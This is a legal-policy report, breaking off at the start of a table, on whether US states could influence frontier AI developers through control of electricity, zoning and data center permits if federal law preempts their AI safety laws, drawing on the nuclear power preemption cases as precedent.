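# Can US states shape frontier AI through energy and land-use law if their AI safety rules are preempted?

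## What would federal preemption take from the states, and what would it leave them?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies train them with very large amounts of computing power, in data centers that need land, electricity, cooling water and permits. Congress can regulate AI as interstate commerce and as a matter of national security. The states control most local matters, including land use and retail electricity rates, and since 2025 a few have also passed AI safety laws.

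The White House, much of the technology industry and some members of both parties in Congress want federal law to displace those state safety laws. If they succeed, a state could no longer tell an AI developer how to manage the risks of its models, but it might still decide whether the developer gets a building site and a power connection, and on what terms. Whether control over sites and power could make up for that loss depends partly on what Congress preempts.

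### Preemption and the police power

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law prevail where the two conflict, and it comes in three forms.

In express preemption, Congress writes a clause listing the state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". In field preemption, federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that courts infer Congress wanted no state rules there, even without such a clause. The radiation safety of nuclear plants is the usual example. Conflict preemption displaces individual state laws, either because a company cannot obey both the state law and federal law or because the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a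 lawsuit under local tort law over a 1987 car that had no driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

States don't need the Constitution to grant them power to legislate. Their police power lets them make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, and zoning, building codes and utility regulation all rest on it. As a rule of thumb, Bullock (2025) suggests in *AI Federalism*, the states' claim is strongest when a problem is purely local, and the federal claim is strongest when it is purely one of interstate commerce or national security. Many problems are both. Airport noise, for example, comes from interstate flights but affects people who live nearby, and courts, legislatures and agencies took decades to work out who should regulate it. Data centers are similar, because a model trained in one county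 serves users everywhere, while the generators and the water use stay in the county.

The airline law also shows how much a preemption clause can leave to the states. Bullock points out that state rules on airport zoning and on liability for damaged luggage survived it. Authority over electricity is divided in a similar way. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave interstate transmission and wholesale sales to a federal commission, the forerunner of today's Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and left retail sales to the states. A data center that buys its power from the local utility is a retail customer, so that sale falls under state authority.

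This is the normal pattern. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed a century of new technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food, and found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area and typically replaces state rules with a federal one. They add a constitutional reason for replacing the rules: under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot merely forbid states to legislate and must regulate private actors itself. That limit is less strict than it sounds, because the Court has accepted the airline law on the ground that it gave carriers a federal right to be free of state rules.

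Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that the case for federal AI rules is strongest for model development, because it is a national market with large economies of scale and the relevant expertise is gathering in the federal government. When they wrote in September 2025, the conflicting state rules that industry feared had not appeared.

### The state safety laws at stake

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. These laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, which only the largest training runs exceed, and they put the heavier duties on developers with large revenues. They address catastrophic risk, roughly defined as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths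 or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The state laws mostly require disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares them with a federal draft, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and decides on internal use and release. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and the risk assessments behind it. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines run up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires audits by an independent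 third party.

None of the three laws limits what a company may train. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the California law light-touch by design and notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with it by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms. He also doubts that Illinois can run a serious audit program for technology companies in other states. The immediate loss from preemption would therefore be modest. Bullock worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny.

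### The federal attempts, 2025 to 2026

House Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption in May 2025, with a clause in that year's budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI models or systems, without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate version shortened the ban to five years and made it a condition of receiving new federal broadband money. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strike it in July 2025.

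The House text exempted state laws that "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement, or reporting procedures" in ways that help the adoption of AI, but that exception would not have covered a county rule meant to slow down a data center. The county would have had to argue instead that its rule was generally applicable, treating AI like any other technology, or that a building is not an AI system.

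After another attempt at preemption failed, this time through the annual defense bill, President Trump acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband funds to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order cannot displace state law without a statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made that objection to each of the administration's moves.

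The order also told White House officials to recommend preemption legislation to Congress, as *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) notes. Section 8 of the order listed subjects that the recommendation should leave to the states, including child safety and "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". This is a direct concession to the states on data centers, but it has two weaknesses. The exception for permitting reforms leaves room for a federal rewrite of permitting, and the passage binds only the officials who drafted the recommendation, so Congress can ignore it.

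The White House published its recommended legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (quoted in Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). It also said states should not penalize developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. States would keep their generally applicable child-protection laws.

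In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for public comment on a policy statement based on conflict preemption. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Butler's group replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

On June 4, 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal disclosure and audit duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training the model, and testing whether it is safe enough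 to release. That list does not include building data centers, although many are built for training.

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists exceptions to preemption for laws of general applicability, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. It lists none for data centers, zoning or permits. Its main infrastructure items are studies, including one of federal rules that unduly burden AI infrastructure and its energy supply.

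The draft's reach was disputed from the first day. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws and displace a California law on disclosing training data. Bullock expected courts to go further. He thought they would look at what a state law does and give little weight to how its drafters labeled it, so a rule that developers could obey only by changing how they train would probably be preempted too. He considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but worse than no bill because of its preemption clause. If courts do judge laws by their function, that would also matter to a state that used its power over electricity to regulate AI safety. Courts have dealt with a similar question in the nuclear cases.

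On July 23 the sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), House bill 9925, which preempts much less than the earlier clause but has no three-year limit. Section 9 would bar states and localities from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the targets. Preemption of those laws is less certain than the sponsors suggest, because one could read "new" to spare duties already in law.

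Section 9 does not mention data centers, electricity, zoning, water or land-use permits. It preserves generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", along with rules on the use of AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing. An ordinary data center rule should not need those exceptions. A noise limit or a groundwater permit falls outside the ban because it imposes no duty to disclose, audit or report anything about catastrophic risk.

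A permit is more likely to be preempted if the state attaches a safety condition to it. The audit provision covers any requirement to obtain certification or "other approval as a condition of, or in connection with" training a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A power contract that depended on a safety audit would fit that description fairly well.

A bill that is silent on land use differs from one that expressly protects it, because a federal law can preempt state rules that its express preemption clause does not cover. In *Geier*, the express clause in the federal auto safety law did not cover the airbag lawsuit, but the Court found conflict preemption anyway. A developer could similarly argue that a hostile zoning or electricity rule obstructs the purpose of a federal AI law.

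### Where the law stood in early December 2026

No federal statute had displaced any state AI safety law by early December 2026, and SB 53 was in force. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. That same week, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data center costs, and no vote on AI regulation was expected soon, according to *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026).

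The premise that states have lost the power to regulate AI safety is therefore legally hypothetical. But federal pressure has affected state legislation even without a statute. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a lighter one built around consumer notices. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator.

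The November midterms changed the odds by giving Democrats control of the House from January 2027, and Trahan is rewriting the leading bill. Her outline of November 19 calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would instead set a ceiling, overriding even stricter state laws on the subjects they cover. With a floor, California could keep SB 53 wherever it was stricter than federal law and could add to it, so states would have much less reason to regulate AI through zoning.

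Someone would still have to decide which of two laws with different structures is more protective. Any bill must also pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Industry is still pressing for a single national rule, as Broadband Breakfast described in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A ceiling like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed in the summer looks less likely than it did then, but it remains possible.

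### Who approves a data center

The approvals that a data center needs before it can run come mostly from state and local bodies. Arrangements differ from state to state, but the usual division of work is this:

- **The electric utility** studies whether its grid can carry the new load, plans the substations and lines, and signs the contract for service.
- **The state utility commission** approves the rates and terms that investor-owned utilities offer, and in many states it also approves new power plants and transmission lines. Utilities owned by cities or by their customers often fall outside its control.
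- **The zoning board**, with the city council or county board above it, decides whether a data center may go on a given piece of land and under what conditions, such as noise limits and distance from homes.
- **The water agency** may be a local supplier that agrees to serve the site or a state office that permits withdrawals from wells and rivers. Some sites deal with both.
- **The air agency**, usually a state or regional body applying the federal Clean Air Act, issues permits for backup diesel generators and for any gas turbines on the site.

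Utilities and regulators size these projects in megawatts, which measure the rate at which a site draws electricity. One megawatt drawn around the clock equals the average use of roughly 800 American homes. Data centers of a few tens of megawatts were already large customers before the AI boom. AI companies now plan single campuses of a gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts, which is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. To connect such a customer, a utility usually has to build new transmission lines, and often new power plants, which need approvals of their own.

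## What did the nuclear power cases let states do?

States that wanted to keep out nuclear power have been in roughly the position that AI preemption would create. Federal law put a federal agency in charge of reactor safety and left the states their powers over electricity and land. Several states used those powers against reactors or their waste, and companies sued. The courts had to decide whether a state may use the powers it kept to get a result it could not order directly, and whether the state's reasons matter. California won the leading case, *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), in the U.S. Supreme Court.

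### How the Atomic Energy Act divides the work

Until 1954 nuclear technology was a federal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work passed in the 1970s to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission alone could license the possession and use of nuclear materials, and it considered national security, public health and safety when it did. It had no authority to decide whether a region needed a new plant or whether the plant was worth its cost. States, which had regulated electric utilities for decades, continued to decide those questions. Section 271 of the Act confirmed this by preserving the authority of state and local agencies over the "generation, sale, or transmission of electric power" from nuclear plants.

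In 1959 Congress added section 274, hoping to make the boundary clearer. Heflin (2023) describes its main provisions in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, a Congressional Research Service report. A state may sign an agreement to take over regulating some radioactive materials, in quantities too small for a chain reaction. The federal commission keeps control over building and operating reactors, and over disposing of materials it considers hazardous enough to need a federal license. Under subsection (k), nothing in the section affects a state's authority "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

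Subsection (k) is a savings clause (a clause that preserves named state powers), but a fairly weak one. It limits only the effect of section 274 and gives the states no new power. It also sorts state laws by purpose, whereas section 271 sorts them by subject. A court that reads subsection (k) literally must determine why a state acted, and a legislature of a hundred or more people rarely acts for one reason. In Heflin's view, the 1959 amendments left the boundary unclear in practice.

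The Act has no clause that lists the state laws it displaces, so nearly all the litigation has been about field preemption and how far the federal field extends. Radioactive releases fall inside that field. Minnesota tried to set its own limits on discharges from a nuclear plant, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the next year without writing an opinion.

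Congress has also limited local authority when it interfered with federal nuclear work. In 1965 an appeals court interpreted section 271 as letting a municipality block transmission lines that the Atomic Energy Commission needed for its own work. Later that year Congress amended the section so that state and local agencies could not use it to restrict the commission's activities, but left their authority over private utilities unchanged.

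### Pacific Gas: a moratorium for economic reasons

The California law responded to a storage problem. Plants kept used reactor fuel, which is intensely radioactive, in pools designed for short-term storage because the industry expected to reprocess the fuel. Reprocessing never became common. By 1983 about 8,000 metric tons of used fuel had accumulated, and forecasters expected 72,000 by the year 2000. A plant with a full pool might have to shut down, with nowhere to put the next load of used fuel and no room to empty the whole reactor core for an inspection or an emergency.

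Building a power plant in California already required a certificate from the state's Energy Commission when the legislature added two conditions for nuclear plants in 1976. The commission had to find, plant by plant, that there would be enough storage for spent fuel. It also could not certify any new nuclear plant until it found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for the permanent disposal of high-level waste. The legislature could overrule such a finding. No approved technology existed in 1976, and by 2023 the federal government still had no permanent means of disposal, so the second condition has worked as a ban.

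The legislature wrote these provisions as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative with a similar waste condition and the stated purpose of preventing harm to California's land and people. Voters rejected the initiative in June 1976, and the legislature's version took effect.

Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal. The Supreme Court declined to decide the dispute over plant-by-plant storage because nobody could yet know whether the commission would find a plant's storage inadequate, but it did rule on the moratorium. The utilities, supported by the federal government, argued that the moratorium entered a field reserved for federal law, contradicted the NRC's judgment about waste, and frustrated Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power.

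Justice Byron White wrote for seven of the nine justices. He first rejected California's boldest argument, that a state may ban new reactors until the federal government has satisfied the state's safety concerns. He wrote that the federal government had "occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers Congress had expressly given to the states, so a moratorium based on safety would be preempted. White added that a state could not regulate the construction or operation of a nuclear plant even for reasons other than safety. He said California's law did not do that, but he did not explain why a law that stops construction does not regulate it.

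The case then depended on whether California had a reason for the law other than safety. The best evidence was a 1976 report in which a state Assembly committee called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The committee reasoned that without a disposal method, waste would clog the fuel cycle and lead to unpredictable costs or reactor shutdowns. The wording of the law was consistent with this reasoning. Proposition 15 would have had California judge whether a disposal method was safe, but the legislature's version left that judgment to the federal government and required only that an approved method exist.

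The utilities gave four reasons to doubt the economic story, and White had an answer to each:

- The moratorium would end as soon as a disposal technology existed, however expensive it was. White replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had chosen a method.
- A state worried about cost would also have barred its utilities from building nuclear plants in other states. There was no sign, White wrote, that they planned to.
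- California's Public Utilities Commission could already turn down an uneconomical plant case by case. White saw no reason why the legislature could not make the same decision for all plants at once.
- Proposition 15 and some companion laws were plainly about safety. Those laws were not before the Court, and the voters had rejected the initiative.

White admitted that this evidence supported more than one reading, but he declined to search further for California's "true motive". He wrote that such searches are often unsatisfactory because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. He also thought it would be pointless, because a state could get the same result by refusing on economic grounds to issue the certificate of public convenience that each new plant needs. If states were misusing that power, Congress could take it away. The Court therefore accepted California's stated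 economic purpose.

Under this test, a state law's purpose decides whether it survives, but the Court largely accepted the state's own account of that purpose. Legislatures with mixed motives, probably including California's in 1976, had good reason to write down the permitted one.

White rejected the other two arguments more briefly. He reasoned that an NRC license means only that it is safe to go ahead with a plant, not that the plant is a wise investment. Because a license does not require anyone to build, a utility could obey both the NRC and California. Congress had passed a nuclear waste law a few months earlier, and the Senate's version would have declared conditions like California's satisfied. The House removed that language "to insure that there be no preemption", as the bill's manager told members, and White refused to read it back into the law. He agreed that Congress wanted to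 promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs", and found that it had left the states enough authority for nuclear development to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a 1946 case in which Iowa could not use its own permit requirement to veto a federal license for a hydroelectric dam. The federal agency in that case was responsible for comprehensive planning of the waterway, while the NRC had no such responsibility for electricity. California therefore won partly because the NRC's job was narrow. If Congress had told the NRC to decide how many reactors the country needed, a state's refusal would have contradicted a federal decision.

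The result surprised many observers because the Court had been deferring to the NRC in other nuclear cases that term, according to a summary that accompanied *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock 1983).

### Blackmun's simpler rule

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that California should win but thought its motive was irrelevant. In his view, Congress had barred states only from deciding how companies must build and run a plant to protect people from radiation. A state could still decide whether to have a plant at all, for any reason it liked. This reading also provides the explanation missing from White's opinion, since a law that prevents a plant from existing does not tell anyone how to run it.

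Blackmun would have upheld a state ban "even if its authors were motivated by fear of a core meltdown". He saw no conflict with the NRC, which allows companies to build reactors but does not order states to accept them. He also noted that the NRC considers the dangers of nuclear power but never compares them with the risks and costs of coal or other sources. If states had to ignore those dangers, as the majority's approach would require, no public body would make that comparison, leaving the choice to the utility that wanted to build.

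Blackmun's rule would have let states be honest about their reasons, but it would also have let a state reject a technology over a danger that Congress had assigned to a federal agency, even after the agency had found that danger acceptable. Only two justices supported the rule. The majority's remarks about safety-based bans were not strictly necessary to the decision, because the Court had found that California's ban was not based on safety, but lower courts have treated those remarks as law ever since.

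### Silkwood and English: damages and effects

The next case came within a year. Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma, and radioactive material contaminated her and her apartment in 1974. After she died in a car crash, her father sued, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that such an award amounts to safety regulation because it punishes and deters unsafe handling of radioactive material.

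In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that an Oklahoma jury could punish a company for practices that the Oklahoma legislature had no power to forbid. The Court reasoned that when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, and later a law on liability for nuclear accidents, it had assumed that injured people could still use state remedies. The Court acknowledged a "tension" in this outcome.

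*English v. General Electric* (1990) also began with a worker, Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina who lost her job after complaining repeatedly about safety violations. She sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and the Court unanimously let her suit go ahead. The case matters mostly because the Court added a test based on a state law's actual effect to the one based on its purpose. Even a law with an innocent purpose falls within the preempted field if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that builders and operators of nuclear facilities make about radiological safety levels. A claim like English's might make a company more careful with employees who report problems, but the Court did not consider that effect direct or substantial enough.

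The test protects ordinary state laws whose influence on safety is remote, but lower courts have also used it to strike down or displace laws that nobody wrote with reactors in mind. A federal trial judge, Karas (2025), in *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, went through several examples:

- In 2017 an appeals court rejected a glider pilot's suit over his arrest near a Duke Energy nuclear plant. Liability for calling the police, it held, would affect decisions about the plant's safety.
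- In 2016 a federal court in Minnesota held that a nuclear worker could not use the state's disability discrimination law against an employer that considered him an alcoholic, because federal rules required the plant to control who had access to it.
- In 2012 another appeals court considered a Vermont requirement that a plant pay into a clean energy fund as a condition of building dry storage for its waste. The judges reasoned that the payment "could easily deter" a utility from building the storage, which might be enough of an effect on safety decisions.

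The Vermont example is the most troubling for a state that wants to charge for its approval. The money was for renewable energy, which has no connection with radiation, but the charge burdened a facility where radiation was a concern.

### Laws that failed because of a safety motive

Utah lost a case over its motive for regulating nuclear waste. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians had agreed to let a group of utilities store spent fuel on its reservation. The state responded with laws that required a state license for storage and required counties to address nuclear waste in their land-use plans. A federal appeals court struck the laws down in *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004). The statutes themselves referred to the effects of nuclear waste on citizens' health and welfare, and Utah offered no evidence of any other reason. Heflin takes this to mean that, at least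 in the courts covering Utah and its neighbors, the state has to produce a nonsafety reason, and the company doesn't have to disprove one.

*Pacific Gas* had left land use, among other subjects, to the states, but Utah still lost. Washington State also lost in 2008, when an appeals court struck down a law meant to stop more waste from arriving at Hanford, a federal nuclear site, until the government had cleaned up the waste already there. The court found that the law had both a forbidden purpose and a forbidden effect.

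The federal license for Vermont Yankee, Vermont's only nuclear plant, ran until March 21, 2012, and the NRC renewed it for another 20 years. But two state statutes required the legislature's approval for the plant to operate past that date, so legislators could close it by doing nothing. Its owner, Entergy, sued. Vermont answered that it wanted more renewable energy and cheaper power, which are permissible aims under *Pacific Gas*.

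In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, checked those aims against the electricity market. Vermont's utilities could already buy power from renewable producers or from other states without closing the Vermont Yankee plant. The plant sold its output on an open wholesale market, so utilities could already choose the cheapest supplier. Vermont also mentioned the risk of having to pay to dismantle the plant, but the NRC already required operators to set money aside for that.

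The court then read the legislative record. One speaker had said, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another understood that only "the feds" could think about safety, and explained that "we carefully don't use that word here". The judges found that those responsible for the law had consistently worried about radiation and had tried "to obfuscate the record" with statements they thought would satisfy *Pacific Gas*. The court struck down both statutes. Entergy closed the plant at the end of 2014 anyway, citing low gas prices.

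It is hard to say how much the transcripts contributed to this result, because the cases differed in other ways. Vermont was trying to close a running plant with a fresh federal license, while California had refused plants that nobody had built. Vermont's economic reasons also failed on their merits, whereas a California committee report had set out a plausible cost problem and the state's statute matched it. Still, the comparison gives legislators an incentive to say less. If two legislatures passed the same law out of the same worry, the one whose members spoke freely in committee would be more likely to lose in court.

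The Second Circuit looked behind the official purpose because, it warned, if courts always accepted that purpose, a legislature could defeat almost any federal law "by simply publishing a legislative committee report" that named some other interest. That is a fair objection to how White handled California, and courts have never really reconciled the two approaches.

### Virginia Uranium and the votes on motive

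The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the matter in a dispute over the country's largest known uranium deposit, at Coles Hill in Virginia. Companies mine uranium ore, mill it into a concentrate, and store the radioactive leftovers, called tailings, usually at the same site. The Atomic Energy Act covers the milling and the tailings but leaves mining on private land to the states. Virginia had banned uranium mining soon after the deposit was discovered in the 1970s.

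The owners of the deposit argued that the ban was really about the dangers of milling and tailings. The Solicitor General, arguing for the federal government, agreed and called Virginia's stated interest in mining a pretext, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019). The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban six to three in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but no opinion had the support of more than three justices.

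| Opinion | Justices | Virginia's ban | May a court look into the state's motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead opinion | Gorsuch, Thomas, Kavanaugh | Valid | Not when the state regulates an activity outside the Act. *Pacific Gas* may have given motive too much weight. |
| Concurrence | Ginsburg, Sotomayor, Kagan | Valid | Not for mining, but it may be proper when the federal government closely regulates the activity for nuclear safety. |
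| Dissent | Roberts, Breyer, Alito | Not valid on this reasoning | Yes, when a law on a subject left to the states has the purpose and effect of regulating a preempted one. |

Justice Neil Gorsuch focused on the activity being regulated. He reasoned that federal authority begins only after someone has removed uranium from the earth, so a ban on mining falls outside the federal field, and subsection (k) does not authorize courts to ask why the state adopted it. He distinguished *Pacific Gas* because California's law had at least come close to a core federal power. He also distrusted "piling inference upon inference about hidden legislative wishes", which risks replacing the compromise that legislators enacted with one that a judge has imagined.

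Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reached the same result but refused to join that discussion, which she thought went well beyond the case. Roll Call's *Virginia wins uranium mining ban battle in Supreme Court* (2019) reports that Gorsuch replied in a footnote that, for the three justices in his group, those considerations were "essential" to resolving the case. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the other two opinions had avoided the question before the Court. Everyone agreed that states may regulate the safety of mining, but the owners claimed that Virginia had used its power over mining to regulate something else.

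Six justices, in the lead opinion and the concurrence, held that motive is irrelevant when a state regulates an activity that the federal statute leaves alone. But six justices, in the concurrence and the dissent, were willing to let courts examine motive in at least some cases. No majority supported either dropping the inquiry or extending it to mining. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, wrote at the time that the decision gave "no clear answer" on the proper role of legislative purpose. The balance may have shifted since, because Ginsburg died in 2020 and Breyer retired in 2022.

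Heflin concludes that *Pacific Gas* still controls. But if a later majority adopted Gorsuch's approach, he thinks states could affect activities they otherwise could not regulate by writing laws about something the Act does not cover, even as a pretext. States would have the most opportunity to do this where a federally regulated activity needs an input that lies outside the federal field, as nuclear power needs uranium ore.

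### Holtec v. New York

The most recent dispute over the motive test arose in New York and concerned the Indian Point nuclear plant on the Hudson River. The last reactor there shut down in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling the plant, planned to treat its radioactive water and release it into the river, as the plant's operators had done for decades. Treatment can't practically remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The estimated radiation exposure from the plant's liquid releases was about a thousandth of the federal limit.

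In February 2023, State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill against radioactive discharges and justified it partly by the risk to health. In May, he and Assembly member Dana Levenberg introduced new bills that dropped the health justification and relied on property values and economic development along the Hudson. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second version in August. The law made it unlawful "to discharge any radiological substance into the Hudson River" while decommissioning a nuclear plant, except where federal law preempted the ban. Holtec sued the next year.

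Karas decided the case on September 24, 2025, using a two-part rule from a 2023 decision in Minnesota. A state law that regulates one of the core activities section 274 reserves to the NRC is preempted if the state enacted it for nuclear safety. A state law that regulates any activity, core or not, is also preempted if it has the direct and substantial effect described in *English*. The rule's first part is somewhat less restrictive than *Pacific Gas*, where White said that states could not regulate the construction or operation of a plant for any reason.

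Disposal of radioactive material is a core activity, so Karas examined New York's motive. He gave no weight to the February bill, just as White had given none to Proposition 15. The sponsors had said openly in debate that health was a federal matter, that they were relying on *Pacific Gas*, and that the economic harm would come from public fear, since buyers and tourists would avoid a river they believed was contaminated. Holtec argued that this was only an indirect safety concern. Karas called the question "a close call" but accepted the economic purpose. He thought New York had tried to "thread a needle" left by *Pacific Gas*, whereas Vermont had hidden what it was doing.

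New York lost on the second part. The ban barred a disposal method that federal rules allowed, so Holtec would have to find another, such as storing the water in tanks, letting it evaporate, or mixing it with clay and hauling it away. New York argued that all the alternatives were safe and that Holtec had not shown any effect on nuclear safety. Karas replied that the test in *English* is whether a law affects decisions about safety levels, not whether it affects safety itself, and that forcing Holtec to make a different decision was enough.

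This is a broad reading of *English*, and a higher court might narrow it. Under this reading, almost any state limit on what a nuclear operator does with radioactive material would be preempted, however good the state's reasons or small the danger. But the reading is consistent with *Pacific Gas*, because a company that never gets permission to build a reactor has no safety decisions for a state law to change.

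Attorney General Letitia James said the following month that New York would appeal, according to *Attorney General Letitia James Will Appeal Indian Point Court Ruling* in the Hudson Valley Press. An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which decided *Shumlin*. No appellate ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. *Holtec* is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts.

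Massachusetts has so far used a different route to stop Holtec, which also owns the closed Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, from releasing the plant's wastewater into Cape Cod Bay. The state's environmental agency blocked the release of up to 1.1 million gallons of what *MassDEP Blocks Holtec's Plan to Discharge Industrial Wastewater into Cape Cod Bay* (Haeffner, 2026) calls treated industrial wastewater. Holtec lost an appeal in September 2026 (Barnes, 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*).

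Massachusetts relied on rules for industrial waste, which makes its motive look better than that of New York, which wrote its law for one plant's radioactive water. Relying on those rules helps less with the decision's effect, because Holtec would still have to find another way to dispose of the water. Section 274 also expressly reserves to the NRC the disposal of nuclear waste "into the ocean or sea", a phrase that fits Cape Cod Bay better than the Hudson. A federal court that followed Karas could find the Massachusetts decision preempted too.

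### The rule a state lawyer would work with

A state may refuse a nuclear plant for economic reasons that it can document. It may not tell a plant how to be safe, and it may not pass a law that forces the plant's operator to make different safety decisions. A lawyer drafting a bill within those limits would probably go through four questions:

1. Does the federal statute leave this activity to the states? If so, as with uranium mining, a court following *Virginia Uranium* should not ask about motive at all. The *English* test could still apply.
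2. Does the bill decide whether something gets built, or how it runs? Refusing a plant before construction is much safer than setting terms for one that already has a federal license.
3. Would the nonsafety reason justify the bill by itself? It should appear in a committee report and match the operative text, and it has to survive a comparison with the facts, which Vermont's reasons did not. Sponsors can acknowledge that safety is a federal matter, as New York's did, but they should not be looking for another word for it.
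4. What would a company have to change in order to comply? If the answer includes a decision about radiological safety, a good motive will not save the bill.

Because of *Silkwood*, states can more easily defend damages suits under state law against preemption. This whole rule depends on a statute that Congress can amend. In 1983, the Court invited Congress to do so if states used their powers to undercut a federal objective.

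## Did state bans on new reactors change the nuclear industry?

In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its moratorium on new reactors. By then no American utility had ordered a reactor for about five years, so the ruling is weak evidence that states could influence the nuclear industry. It is more useful to compare states that had bans with states that didn't, and to look at how, in the 1980s, utility commissions made shareholders pay for badly managed reactors and New York refused to help a finished plant get its federal license.

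### What the states required

The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) lists 16 states that have restricted new reactors since the 1970s. Rhode Island acted in 1974 and California in 1976. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favors nuclear power, gives the lack of a federal site for nuclear waste as the main reason. It also mentions safety, cost overruns and public opposition, which grew after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

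Only Minnesota banned new plants outright, in 1994. Most other states that restricted new plants set a condition that a developer could not meet by itself, and some combined several conditions. *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell 2006) compared these conditions for the Wisconsin legislature.

| Condition for a new reactor | States that adopted it | States that have dropped or loosened it |
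|---|---|---|
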